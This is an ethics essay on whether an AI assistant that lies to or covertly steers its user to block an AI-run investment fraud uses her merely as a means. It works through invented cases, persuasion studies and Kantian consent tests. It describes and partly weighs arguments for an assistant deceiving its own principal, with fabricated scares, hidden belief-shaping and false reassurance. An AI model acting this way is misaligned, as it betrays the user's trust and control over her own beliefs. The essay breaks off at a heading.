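# Does an AI Assistant That Manipulates Its User to Protect Them Use Them as a Means?

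## The objection and the cases that test it

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or getting around their judgement. People mostly manipulate others for their own gain, but protective manipulation is done to protect the manipulated person from a threat. For example, a daughter whose father can no longer drive safely might hide his car keys and tell him they are lost. AI systems are now persuasive enough to do this, and the threat may itself be an AI system. One objection to their doing this, rooted in Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, is that the protector uses the person it is protecting.

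Mara, an invented user, has $40,000 in savings. For some weeks she has been chatting online with a new friend who seems to have a talent for investing. The friend is an AI system run by fraudsters (the hostile system), and it has nearly talked her into sending the money. Mara's own AI assistant can read her messages and has good evidence of the fraud. It could warn her or lie to her, and we assume for now that a lie is more likely to stop her.

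The case for lying is easy to make. A false belief would do Mara little harm, while the transfer would take all her savings. The hostile system will plant whatever belief gets the money, so an assistant that sticks to honest warnings has fewer ways to influence her. Whose interests the manipulator serves also seems to matter. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one AI agent that nudges a person to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another that gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer. Only the second agent seems to be exploiting the person.

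But the assistant would be treating Mara much as the fraudsters do. Both choose an outcome first and then look for a belief that will lead her to it. The assistant chooses a better outcome, but neither it nor the fraudsters reason with her.

### How realistic this is

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with over 100 contributing experts, found that AI systems in experiments were often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. They also found that criminals use AI-generated content to get people to send money, but found little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or works better than human manipulation outside the laboratory. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI systems with experts as well, in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute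 and Oxford covering four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved them 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics, had three weeks' notice and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more.

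The pound at stake in the study is far less than Mara's $40,000. The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. But that fading wouldn't protect Mara, since the fraudsters need to persuade her only until the transfer clears. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If Mara is like them, she will probably miss both the hostile system's lies and the assistant's.

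The study closest to her situation, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), looked at romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build a friendship or romance over weeks and then steer the victim to a fake investment platform. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners they were told were human, one of whom was an AI agent. The rate of compliance with requests was 46% for the agent and 18% for the human operator. The sample is too small to give the exact figures much weight, but the direction of the difference fits the larger experiments.

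*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second AI system could protect users from a manipulative adviser. In the study, 120 people made four decisions, including a choice between investment funds, and in half of them the AI adviser had a hidden goal. The adviser achieved that goal 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% of the time when a second model watched the conversation and privately warned the user. The temptation to lie to users to protect them comes from the cases where open warnings fail.

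### Five cases

How bad the manipulation is may depend on how it works, so we need more than one story about Mara. In each case below, the assistant is right about the hostile system and its plan succeeds.

*Scare.* The assistant tells Mara that people who paid into this scheme lost their homes as well as their savings. The scheme is dangerous, but the assistant invented the part about the homes. The claim makes Mara overestimate the danger and frightens her so much that she doesn't pay.

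*Dislodge.* The hostile system has convinced Mara that the profits on her screen are real money. Over several days, without telling her what it is doing, the assistant phrases its replies so that she comes to doubt this one belief. It changes nothing else in her mind. Once the belief weakens, her own caution keeps her from paying.

*Relay.* The assistant tells Mara, falsely, that her bank is auditing every large transfer this month. This does not deter her from making the transfer, because she thinks it is honest, but she mentions the audit to the hostile system, which gives up. Her false belief protects her because it leads her to repeat the claim sincerely to the hostile system.

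In *Crossfire*, the assistant posts a false maintenance notice in a channel that Mara and the hostile system both read. The notice lists a new connection address for automated services. The hostile system reconnects to that address, which is dead, and is disconnected. Mara also believes the notice, but her error contributes nothing to the defence.

In *Decoy*, the assistant tells Mara that her new friend has passed a check and is safe to keep chatting with. The aim is for investigators to trace the hostile system through the conversation and protect its other victims. They can do this only if she keeps talking, and she keeps talking because she falsely believes she is safe.

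As a rough test of the difference, suppose the assistant does exactly the same things but the intended change in Mara's mind doesn't happen, because she doesn't read the message or isn't fooled by it. In Scare and Dislodge, she pays. In Relay, she has nothing to pass on, and in Decoy, she may well stop chatting before anyone has traced anything. Crossfire is the only case where the defence works just as before. Anyone who finds Crossfire as objectionable as Scare must therefore be objecting to something other than the use of Mara, perhaps the deception itself.

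Two of the cases are odd in other ways. Dislodge leaves Mara with a truer picture of the world than she had before, which is not what people usually complain of in manipulation. Decoy, included as a contrast, is not strictly protective manipulation, because the people it protects are strangers and every further message gives the hostile system another chance to get Mara's money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that shows users when a chatbot is manipulating them, raises the concern that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", alerting people to the manipulation while implicitly reassuring them that it is safe to stay. That false reassurance would be an unintended effect of the tool's design, whereas Decoy uses false reassurance deliberately.

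### The argument

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. The assistant uses Mara as a means. That is, it acts on her so that some part or feature of her, such as a belief or a fear, helps to bring about its end.
2. This use harms her, or takes something she has a right to control.
3. She has not consented to it and has no duty to bear it.
4. Harmful use of that kind is wrong, except perhaps to prevent far greater harm.

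Therefore the manipulation is wrong.

Premise (1) does not by itself imply wrongdoing, since Mara uses the bank clerk as a means whenever she pays in a cheque, and nobody objects to that. But the premise does limit which cases the objection applies to, because it is true of Scare and seems false of Crossfire.

Premise (2) has some support. According to Bengio and colleagues, many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour. This reasoning is harder to apply to Mara, who was not in full control before the assistant intervened and, in Dislodge, arguably has more control afterwards.

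The argument also has a gap near the end. Premise (4) has an exception, so the conclusion follows only if that exception does not apply. It may apply in Scare, because the difference between a week of needless fear and the loss of $40,000 looks large. A defender of the objection has to deny that the difference is large enough, or explain why saving Mara herself from that loss cannot excuse using her.

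### Terms from the ethics of defence

Premises (3) and (4) use terms that philosophers developed for thinking about killing and wounding in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) is a good guide to them. Its examples involve grenades and runaway trolleys, not chat assistants, so applying the terms to Mara is an extension that those philosophers have not endorsed.

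A right against harm is a moral claim that others not inflict that harm, and it keeps some force even when a more important good outweighs it.

A person is liable to a defensive harm when they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because they are responsible for an unjust threat. A man who is trying to murder his neighbour is liable in this sense, and if the neighbour can survive only by killing him, the killing does not wrong him. Mara may have been careless, but she is not threatening anyone. Some philosophers use "liable" more broadly, to cover any cost that a person has a duty to bear, such as paying taxes. Premise (3) mentions duties for that reason. Decoy casts some doubt on the premise, since one might think that Mara has a duty to accept a little inconvenience to save other people from ruin. It is much less clear whether such a duty could include being lied to.

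A lesser-evil justification applies only when infringing a right that a person still has prevents much greater harm than it does. Many people also think that the person whose right was infringed has a claim to compensation afterwards. If the assistant can justify Scare only in this way, it still owes Mara something when the danger has passed, and telling her the truth seems to be the minimum.

On some accounts, people may give extra weight to their own interests, or to those of people close to them, when defending themselves or those people, but a third party without such ties may not. Nobody is attacking the assistant, so it cannot appeal to its own survival. Several philosophers add that someone defending another person needs that person's consent, or at least must not go ahead against their valid refusal. A human bodyguard can usually ask for consent, but the assistant can hardly ask Mara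 whether it may frighten her with a false story without revealing that the story is false.

The textbook cases also differ from Scare in who bears the harm. In them, an attacker threatens a victim, a defender harms the attacker, and the argument is about whether the attacker is liable to that harm or whether some of it may fall on an innocent person nearby. In Scare, any harm from the defence falls on the victim, while the hostile system loses a sale.

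According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one claim popular with non-consequentialists (philosophers who deny that outcomes alone determine what is right) is that harming people by using them is harder to justify than harming them in other ways. This gives premise (4) respectable support, but only from one side of the debate. A reader who thinks that only outcomes count will reject the premise and will probably tell the assistant to lie whenever lying has the best outcome overall, including any damage the habit does to trust.

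Readers who accept the premise still have to apply it to a loss of confidence in a belief, which is much less tangible than a wound. If the neighbour breaks the jealous man's leg, he obviously harms him. In Dislodge, Mara loses confidence in a false belief that was about to cost her $40,000, and it takes an argument to show that this loss harms her or that she was entitled to keep the belief.

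## Whether manipulation harms a person or takes something that is theirs

Premise (4) is a version of the means principle, which philosophers mostly framed with broken bodies and lost lives in mind. Breaking a man's leg both harms him and takes something that is his, and in such cases it seldom matters which we object to. Changing someone's beliefs can involve one without the other, which is why premise (2) mentions both. Dislodge leaves Mara better informed than before, so if anything is wrong with it, the problem is probably that it takes something that is hers.

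Suppose the assistant tells Mara about a real woman who paid into the same scheme, lost all her savings and now works nights at seventy to cover her rent. Every detail is true, Mara's fear matches the danger she is in, and she is too frightened to pay. Few people would condemn this warning. If an account of manipulation implies that it is wrong along with Scare, the account is not much use to someone defending the objection.

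### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulators bypass a person's reasoning altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Taken literally, this doesn't cover Scare, because Mara reasons perfectly well there: people lost their homes, she has a home, so she had better not pay. The fault is in what the assistant gave her to reason from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), widening the idea to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, since graphic pictures of what smoking does are not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information. The wider idea would also count the accurate warning as manipulative. One could answer that fear of a real danger is a rational response, which seems right, but then we need another way to tell fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones. Klenk (2024),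 in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often accept testimony at face value, without conscious reasoning, so a strict version of the idea would count any warning that Mara simply believes as manipulative.

Dislodge is hard to classify because much depends on how the assistant's phrasing influences the user. If the assistant keeps asking whether she has tried to withdraw her profits, it engages her reasoning, and hardly anyone would object. If it keeps pairing the word "profit" with a faint hint of doubt until the word feels wrong to her, it bypasses her reasoning. Only the second version seriously tests the premise.

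Robert Noggle's account fits Scare much better. He proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. In Scare, the assistant gives Mara a false belief and more fear than the facts warrant. The accurate warning is not manipulation on this account, and apparently neither is Dislodge, because doubt is the right attitude to imaginary profits. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account influencer-centred. Its test is whether the influencer regards the new state of mind as faulty, so an assistant that sincerely but wrongly believed in the lost homes would not be manipulating Mara by telling her about them.

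Other philosophers with similar views would judge Dislodge more harshly. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who disguises bad reasons as good ones. Massimo Renzo includes cases in which a manipulator gets people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Scare fits this description, since Mara ought not to pay, but a threat to her home isn't the reason. Dislodge may fit it too, if the sound of a word moves her rather than any fact about the money.

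Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition clearly covers Dislodge and excludes the accurate warning. In Scare, Mara can see that the assistant is telling her a story to stop her, but she doesn't know that it made part of the story up. Klenk objects that the definition needs to specify what must stay hidden, which could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If hiding that a claim is false is enough, Scare counts as manipulation, and so does every other successful lie. He also doubts that manipulation has to be hidden. A buyer can know why the estate agent has filled the house with the smell of fresh cookies and still be the target of manipulation.

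Klenk himself proposes that an influence is manipulative if it aims at some goal and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. He thinks this suits AI systems better than Noggle's account does, because it doesn't require an intention to trick anyone. We can ask instead what function a message has. Both Scare and Dislodge count as manipulation on this view, assuming that the assistant chose the invented homes and the doubtful phrasing because they would work.

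More awkwardly, the accurate warning may also count as manipulation. If the assistant ran twenty true stories past a simulation of Mara and sent the one that frightened her most, every word would be true, but the assistant would not have chosen the story to show her the reasons. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual message with the one it would have produced if it had been trying to reveal reasons, and treating any difference as a sign of manipulation. By that test, the warning would be fine if an honest adviser would have picked the same story. He admits that generative AI systems might necessarily be manipulative by his criterion, which would blur the line between their legitimate and illegitimate uses.

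### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a single thing that can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argues that the word "manipulation" is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen holds that cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, and that calling something manipulation involves seeing the person as a mechanism that someone else operates. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he thinks it includes a lot of ordinary tact, such as soothing someone's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth. Dislodge could pass for that kind of tact if less money were at stake.

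*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on making AI systems pursue what people want, is more sceptical still. It argues that there may be no principled line between counsel and manipulation, or at least none that would help in building a safe AI system. When Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, we feel that the press came from Bob's free will. The essay objects that this feeling treats a person's will as uncaused, when everyone's desires have causes. It also suggests that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it.

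The essay then considers possible replacements. One standard compares what a person wants after talking to the AI system with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but this would count against telling Mara plain facts, such as that her friend is a fraud. A more promising standard is what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Dislodge would then look like counsel, because it moves Mara's beliefs towards those she would reach through her own reflection. Scare moves her towards the right decision, but she would reject the belief it gives her about the homes if she reflected on it. The essay treats this standard as worth considering, but offers no way to train an AI system to care about it.

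The objection doesn't depend on an agreed definition of manipulation, since premise (2) doesn't contain the word. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill recommends that, for many practical purposes, we identify the feature people complain of and ask whether it is a problem. In Scare, that feature is a false belief and the fear that comes with it, and in Dislodge, it is a change that someone else makes to Mara's mind without telling her.

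### False belief as a loss of welfare

False beliefs often have bad effects. If Mara thinks her home is at risk, she might lose a week's sleep and pay a solicitor she doesn't need. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that a false belief can also be part of a harm, not only its cause. They assume that a person's welfare is the fulfilment of her desires, and that a desire is fulfilled when what she wants happens or is true, whether or not she finds out. If a dying woman wants her novel to appear after her death, her welfare is lower if it never does. Fehige and Wessels claim that most people, most of the time, want not to be wrong about most things, and want this for its own sake. If Mara is like that, her false belief about the homes frustrates one of her desires as soon as she has it, even if it affects nothing else and nobody tells her the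 truth.

This only weakly supports premise (2) in Scare. The harm depends on the desire, so if Mara didn't care what happened to other people's houses, this particular harm may not exist. Fehige and Wessels accept that such desires are probably contingent. They sketch an argument that every false belief frustrates a desire, roughly because beliefs tend to track the truth and a tendency is a sort of desire, but they decline to defend it. Mara's wish not to be wrong must also be weighed against everything she wants the $40,000 for. Fehige and Wessels hold that we ought to bring about as much value as we can, and here that would probably mean telling the lie, unless the habit of lying did enough damage elsewhere. Someone defending the objection can use their account of harm but will need a different account of duty.

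Mara's error in Crossfire can reduce her welfare in the same way, although the assistant gains nothing from it. In Dislodge she is probably better off, because she wanted not to be wrong about the profits and is now less wrong. She may also want nobody to secretly change her beliefs. Fehige and Wessels leave aside the particular ways people cause false beliefs, but on a theory that counts desires, her desire not to have her beliefs secretly changed would count too.

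Harm to the target is probably not the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if it were, manipulation that benefits its target could not be even slightly wrong, which most people find implausible. It gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems justified on balance, but it also seems that helping her without manipulation would have been better. Mara's situation is similar, except that Irving protects a decision Tonya had already made, and Mara has not decided against this scheme. The closest she has to such a decision is her general caution, which Dislodge relies on and Scare mostly overwhelms.

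### Knowing what one is doing

People also need true beliefs to guide their own lives. If Mara sends $40,000 to criminals while believing that she is investing it, then in a clear sense she hasn't chosen to do what she is doing. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil connects the wrong of deception with self-guidance and distinguishes the duty not to deceive from the duty not to lie.

If Mara doesn't believe the story about the homes, the assistant has lied to her without deceiving her. It could also deceive her without lying, for example by mentioning only victims who lost their homes for unrelated reasons and letting her draw the wrong conclusion. Self-guidance explains what is bad about deceiving her, because deception gives her a false picture of her situation. If the lie she didn't believe was wrong, it was wrong for some other reason.

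On this view, Scare is milder than it first looks. Mara knows that she is keeping her money out of a dangerous scheme, but she is wrong about one of her reasons. A critic could answer that people also guide themselves by their reasons, and that Mara thinks she is saving her home when she is not. That seems fair, but her mistake is still much smaller than the one the fraudsters wanted her to make.

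Relay is worse in this respect, even though it frightens nobody. The assistant has Mara deliver the message that makes the hostile system give up, while she thinks she is just making conversation. In Dislodge, by contrast, she regains a roughly correct idea of what the transfer would be and becomes better able to guide herself.

### A right over one's own mind

Welfare and self-guidance do little to explain why Dislodge might bother someone, but a right to control one's own mind might explain it. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021), Douglas and Forsberg note that many states recognise a legal right against significant interference with one's body without consent, and that some people have called for a similar right for the mind. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that everyone has such a right. He claims that it best explains why one person's influence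 on another's mind seems wrong in the cases he describes. He also argues that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, and others may not interfere with them as they please.

This is the closest equivalent to the man's claim over his leg. It also bears directly on the means principle, because the philosopher Jonathan Quong ties that principle to what a person has a rightful claim over.

Douglas limits the right to some of the actions that change our mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The clearest examples are physical interventions in the brain without consent, but he also includes subliminal images and conditioning, such as the use of loot boxes (virtual boxes with unpredictable prizes) in computer games. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes the right as covering actions that "significantly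 alter" a person's mental states.

If we apply this to Mara, Dislodge may be a worse infringement than Scare. Phrasing that slowly wears down a belief is much like conditioning, and it could have worked just as well if the profits had been real. In Scare, Mara responds to what looks like a good reason, and she would presumably calm down if she learned it was false.

Someone might object that the lie is insensitive to reasons too, because the assistant would have told it whatever had happened to those people's homes. Whether this is right depends on whether the process starts when the assistant chooses its words or when Mara reads them. If it starts with the assistant's choice, nearly every lie that changes someone's mind could infringe the right. Some readers will welcome that result, but an ordinary lie is not much like tampering with a brain, so the comparison with bodily interference becomes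 weaker. It is also unclear whether weakening a single belief is a significant change, since the belief is a small part of Mara's mind but she was about to stake her savings on it.

### Beliefs that were already corrupted

In Scare, the hostile system gave Mara false beliefs about a friend and some profits. It had no need to change her beliefs about what happened to other investors' homes, and the assistant corrupted those itself. So a defender of the assistant would be wrong to say that Mara had nothing left to lose because the hostile system had already taken control of her beliefs.

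The defence also permits too much. If being deceived once cancelled a person's claim over her own mind, a second gang of fraudsters could excuse deceiving her on the grounds that the first gang already had. She keeps that claim after being deceived, just as someone whose house has been broken into still owns it.

The defence is more convincing in Dislodge, because the assistant changes only the belief that the hostile system planted, and Mara has no obvious interest in keeping that belief. But someone who removes a splinter from a sleeping woman's hand has still handled her hand. If she minds, pointing out that the splinter wasn't hers does little to answer her complaint. Her complaint would be modest, though, and it might disappear if she had agreed to such help in advance.

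In Scare, the assistant leaves the planted belief alone and adds a second one strong enough to override it. To see whether this restores Mara's control, suppose the fraudsters come back a month later with a scheme in which plainly no one has ever lost a home. She has lost her main reason for refusing, and she didn't learn from the assistant's story that the old profits were imaginary. The assistant may have to lie to her again. Her money has stayed safe, but only because first one system and then the other decided what she would fear or hope for. After Dislodge, by contrast, she has some idea that figures on a screen may not be money, and she can use it against the new scheme without help.

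Even so, Dislodge improves Mara's judgement only because the assistant happens to be right. The same technique could have weakened a true belief, and she would have had no way to notice. After the accurate warning, she could have checked what she was told by looking up the woman who lost her savings.

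## Using a person and using them merely as a means

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires us to use the humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he means, roughly, the capacity to set one's own ends and act on rational principles. His example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, although he knows he never will. Kant holds that this is wrong because the lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower is treating him, and so cannot "contain the end" of the action in himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes that much of the modern debate about mere use stems from that short passage.

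Kant allows ordinary use of other people, such as Mara's use of the bank clerk. But Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, reads him as absolutely prohibiting the use of a person merely as a means, however much harm it would prevent. Our objection is milder because premise (4) allows an exception. A strict Kantian could skip premises (2) to (4) and argue that the assistant uses Mara merely as a means, which nobody may ever do. To assess that argument, we need to know what counts as using someone and when that amounts to using them merely as a means.

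### What counts as use

Using someone takes more than intentionally doing something to them to achieve your end. Suppose an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall through a balcony railing. She pushes him to achieve her end, but it seems wrong to say that she uses him, because he is just in the way.

In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy (2022) adopts a definition by the philosopher Samuel Kerstein that handles this case. An agent uses another person if and only if (1) she intentionally does something to or with that person, or some aspect of them, to realise her end, and (2) she intends the presence or participation of that person, or some aspect of them, to contribute to realising it. The usher meets only the first condition, since she would have been happier if the spectator had stayed at home.

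In Relay, the assistant intends Mara's sincerity to convince the hostile system, and in Scare it intends her fear to stop the payment, so it uses her in both. In Crossfire it intends nothing from her. By Kerstein's definition, it also uses her in Dislodge, because it counts on her own caution to keep her from paying once it has cleared a false belief out of the way. Clearing away the belief would, by itself, resemble the usher's push.

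On this definition, a doctor who gives a patient a drug to save his life is using him, because she does something to him in order to keep him alive and intends his body to contribute by responding to the drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Derek Parfit finds this implausible, while others accept it and point to doctors who use patients in a drug study that is also meant to improve those patients' condition. Parfit's view has some appeal, because we normally use one thing for the sake of another, and the doctor is acting for the patient's own sake. If acting for someone's sake rules out using them, premise (1) is doubtful, because the assistant is acting for Mara's sake.

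However, a doctor can repair a patient's heart with a vein from the patient's leg. The doctor uses the vein, and Kleingeld reports Kant's view that someone who uses part of another person's body uses the person. Scare is more like the vein than the drug, because the assistant uses one thing of Mara's, her fear for her home, to protect another, her savings. Relay is a clearer case of using a person, since Mara carries a message without knowing it. We would say that someone had used a messenger in this way even if the message saved the messenger's life.

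### Whether Mara could agree

Onora O'Neill reads Kant's remark about the lender as a test of possible consent. On her reading, we use people merely as means if we act in ways they cannot possibly consent to, and they can consent only if, by refusing, they could stop or change what we are doing. A mugging victim can't do this, and neither can a customer whom a repairman tricks into paying for work her fridge doesn't need.

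Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, offers a similar test. A person can assent to an action only if they know what is going on and have some power over it, so any action that depends on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness fails the test. She considers a lender who sees through the false promise but hands over the money anyway. She argues that he is either giving the money away or pretending to accept a promise. He can't accept the false promise for what it is, because his knowing about it changes the transaction.

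Scare and Relay both fail this test. If Mara knew that the assistant had invented the lost homes, the story wouldn't frighten her. If she knew there was no audit, she could only pretend to pass on news of one. Korsgaard says a deceiver works out which levers to pull to get the choice they want from another person, whose reason is "worked, like a machine". This fairly describes how the assistant chose its story.

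Mara's wish to keep her money makes no difference on this view. Korsgaard takes Kant's phrase about containing the end to mean that the other person must have a chance to choose whether to contribute to that end. Mara never gets that chance, even if she would gladly have contributed.

The test seems too strict in a case very similar to Relay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the case from Parfit, who thinks that people would consent to some life-saving lies if they could. You tell an innocent witness a lie, and she repeats it to Brown, a criminal who would otherwise kill her. If you had told her the truth and asked her to lie to Brown, she couldn't have done it convincingly. Many people would find it odd to say that you used her merely as a means. The stakes are higher than in Relay, but stakes play no part in O'Neill's and Korsgaard's tests, so anyone who denies that you used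 her merely as a means has to give up the tests or change them.

Korsgaard agrees that every lie fails the Formula of Humanity, including a lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. But she thinks the formula describes an ideal of human relations, and that in dealing with evil, morality sometimes allows or even requires what would be wrong under that ideal. She also argues that lying to the murderer passes another of Kant's tests, the Formula of Universal Law, which permits us to follow only principles that everyone could act on. The murderer assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers.

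Her argument is about lying to a deceiver, whose own deception has put him in what she calls "a morally unprotected position." In our cases, that could apply only to the hostile system, since Mara hasn't deceived anybody. The lie in Relay might still pass the Formula of Universal Law, because Mara doesn't know she is a fraud victim and would believe in the audit even if assistants always told fraud victims this lie. The lie in Scare is less likely to pass, because Mara knows from the warning that she is in danger, and if all assistants exaggerated their warnings, she would learn to discount them.

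On a more lenient reading of Kant's phrase, the test is whether the other person could share the agent's end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one version, on which I can't share your end if pursuing it would defeat an end of mine that I would refuse to give up even if I knew what your success would bring about. The lender wants his money back, so he can't share the borrower's end of never repaying it. Mara wants to invest, but she would drop the plan if she knew what the investment was. She can therefore share the end in Relay, which is that the hostile system believes there is an audit, and probably the end in Scare too.

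But sharing an end doesn't settle whether someone may trick you into serving it. Parfit makes this point in *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002) with a robber who is much poorer than his victim. The victim might be willing to give him the money, and Kant could still say that she couldn't rationally consent to being forced to hand it over. The end-sharing test also gives odd results when two tennis players each want to be the year's top player. Neither can share the other's end, so the test seems to imply that each uses the other merely as a means, even in a fair match.

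### The unconscious jogger

Kerstein raised a problem for O'Neill's test. A jogger has collapsed in the park and isn't breathing, and a passer-by gives her CPR. Since she is unconscious, she can't consent or refuse. O'Neill's test implies that the passer-by uses her merely as a means and acts wrongly, which hardly anyone believes.

One could say instead that an agent uses someone merely as a means only if the agent has made that person's consent impossible. The passer-by didn't knock the jogger out, so he would not count as using the jogger merely as a means. This revision doesn't help the assistant, because its own lie prevents Mara from consenting. The revised test also misses some terrible acts. If one man drugs a woman and another, who had nothing to do with the drugging, assaults her, the test gives no ground for saying that the second man used her merely as a means.

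Kleingeld replaces possible consent with actual consent and looks at the agent's reasoning. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses them without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way for that end. The condition refers to principle because a person might consent when the agent would have used them regardless. For example, a dictator might perform dangerous medical experiments on prisoners, one of whom agrees because he thinks the results will benefit humanity. The dictator would have experimented on him anyway, so she still uses him merely as a means.

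Consent that results from deceit or manipulation is not genuine, so Mara's willingness to chat about the audit doesn't count as consent to Relay. It also doesn't matter whether she ought to agree. Kleingeld says we may not trick an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if he has a duty to contribute. So if the assistant uses Mara in Scare and Relay, it uses her merely as a means.

She replies that the passer-by doesn't use the jogger at all, because his end is to save the jogger's life and his means is giving CPR. She thinks the case looks like a problem only because influential English translations have Kant forbidding us to "treat" people merely as means, when he wrote about "using" them. By contrast, a man who roams the parks looking for people to revive so that he can become famous would be using the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, although he would still be permitted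 to revive her. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children a fair price only because it is good for business, likewise does the right thing for a bad reason.

If this reply works, the assistant's defenders could likewise say that the assistant's end is for Mara to keep her savings and its means is telling a story, so it doesn't use Mara.

Fahmy finds the reply unconvincing. Kleingeld says that an agent uses someone if, in the agent's practical reasoning, that person serves to realise or promote the agent's ends. It is hard to see why the jogger doesn't meet this condition, since nobody can save her life by CPR without her body being there, and Kleingeld accepts that using someone's body is using them. Fahmy also thinks the condition leaves out cases it should include. A thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car may never think about the owner, yet Kant regards attacks on people's property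 as clear examples of mere use. She prefers Kerstein's definition. On that definition the passer-by does use the jogger, so the actual-consent test incorrectly implies that he acts wrongly.

This objection seems right, but even if it fails, the reply does little to help the assistant. In Relay, the plan includes a step that Mara has to carry out, so the assistant plainly treats her in its reasoning as something that promotes its end. Scare is less clear, but that plan also depends on a decision of hers, whereas the jogger doesn't have to decide anything. It would be strange to say that the assistant relies on Mara's fear to change her decision but doesn't use her.

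The actual-consent test also has trouble outside emergencies. In an example from Japa Pallikkathayil, you decide whether to wear a coat by looking out of the window to see if people in the street are wearing them. You use these people without asking, and you probably would not stop if they objected. You do not wrong them unless they have some right not to be looked at.

### Asking what the assistant owes her

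Fahmy concludes that a lack of consent matters only when the agent has a duty that requires consent. For her, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and this use violates a duty X owes to Y. Some of these duties are consent-sensitive: the other person can release us from them, as an owner does when she lends us her car. Others hold even with consent. She argues, for instance, that on Kant's view we may not kill a person for our own purposes even if they agree. The passer-by in the park violates neither kind of duty, so he uses the jogger, but not merely as a means.

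On Fahmy's account, whether the assistant merely uses Mara depends on whether it owes her the truth. If it does, Mara could presumably release it from that duty but hasn't, so Scare and Relay are cases of mere use. If the duty lapses when a lie is needed to protect her, they are not. We can't use the account to decide whether the duty lapses, and Fahmy accepts that we need to know some of our duties before we can apply it. She compares mere use to wrongful coercion, which we also can't identify without knowing what people owe each other.

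The comparison is persuasive, but it weakens the short Kantian argument against the assistant. That argument was supposed to show that lying to Mara is wrong because it uses her merely as a means. On Fahmy's account, we have to show that the lie violates a duty to Mara before we can call it mere use. The case against the assistant then depends mostly on premises (2) and (3), which concern what the assistant takes from her and why she doesn't have to put up with it.

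Fahmy describes one duty that might favour the assistant. People who are unconscious or drunk can't give valid consent, and we can't respect them in quite the way we respect people who can. She thinks we should treat a drunk person somewhat like a young child. More generally, she thinks we should protect people with impaired agency from immediate harm and restore their agency where possible, while doing them as little harm as we can. This duty doesn't depend on their consent, because they can't validly release us from it.

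Like them, Mara can't give valid consent, because she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. She thinks she is making an investment. But she can follow an explanation, ask questions and change her mind, which the jogger can't do at all and a drunk person can't do well. If being deceived put someone in this group, we could treat anyone who had been lied to like a child. Private warnings succeeded in the experiment by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, which also suggests that many deceived people can make good use of the truth.

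The resemblance would be closer if the hostile system had spent weeks teaching Mara to distrust every warning, so that nothing the assistant said could convince her. Even then, the duty to restore her agency would favour Dislodge, which leaves her better able to guide herself, over Scare and Relay, which only protect her money. Fahmy also denies that we may override the wishes of competent adults even to save their lives, so she would presumably not let the assistant do so to protect their money.

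### An assistant that cares about her

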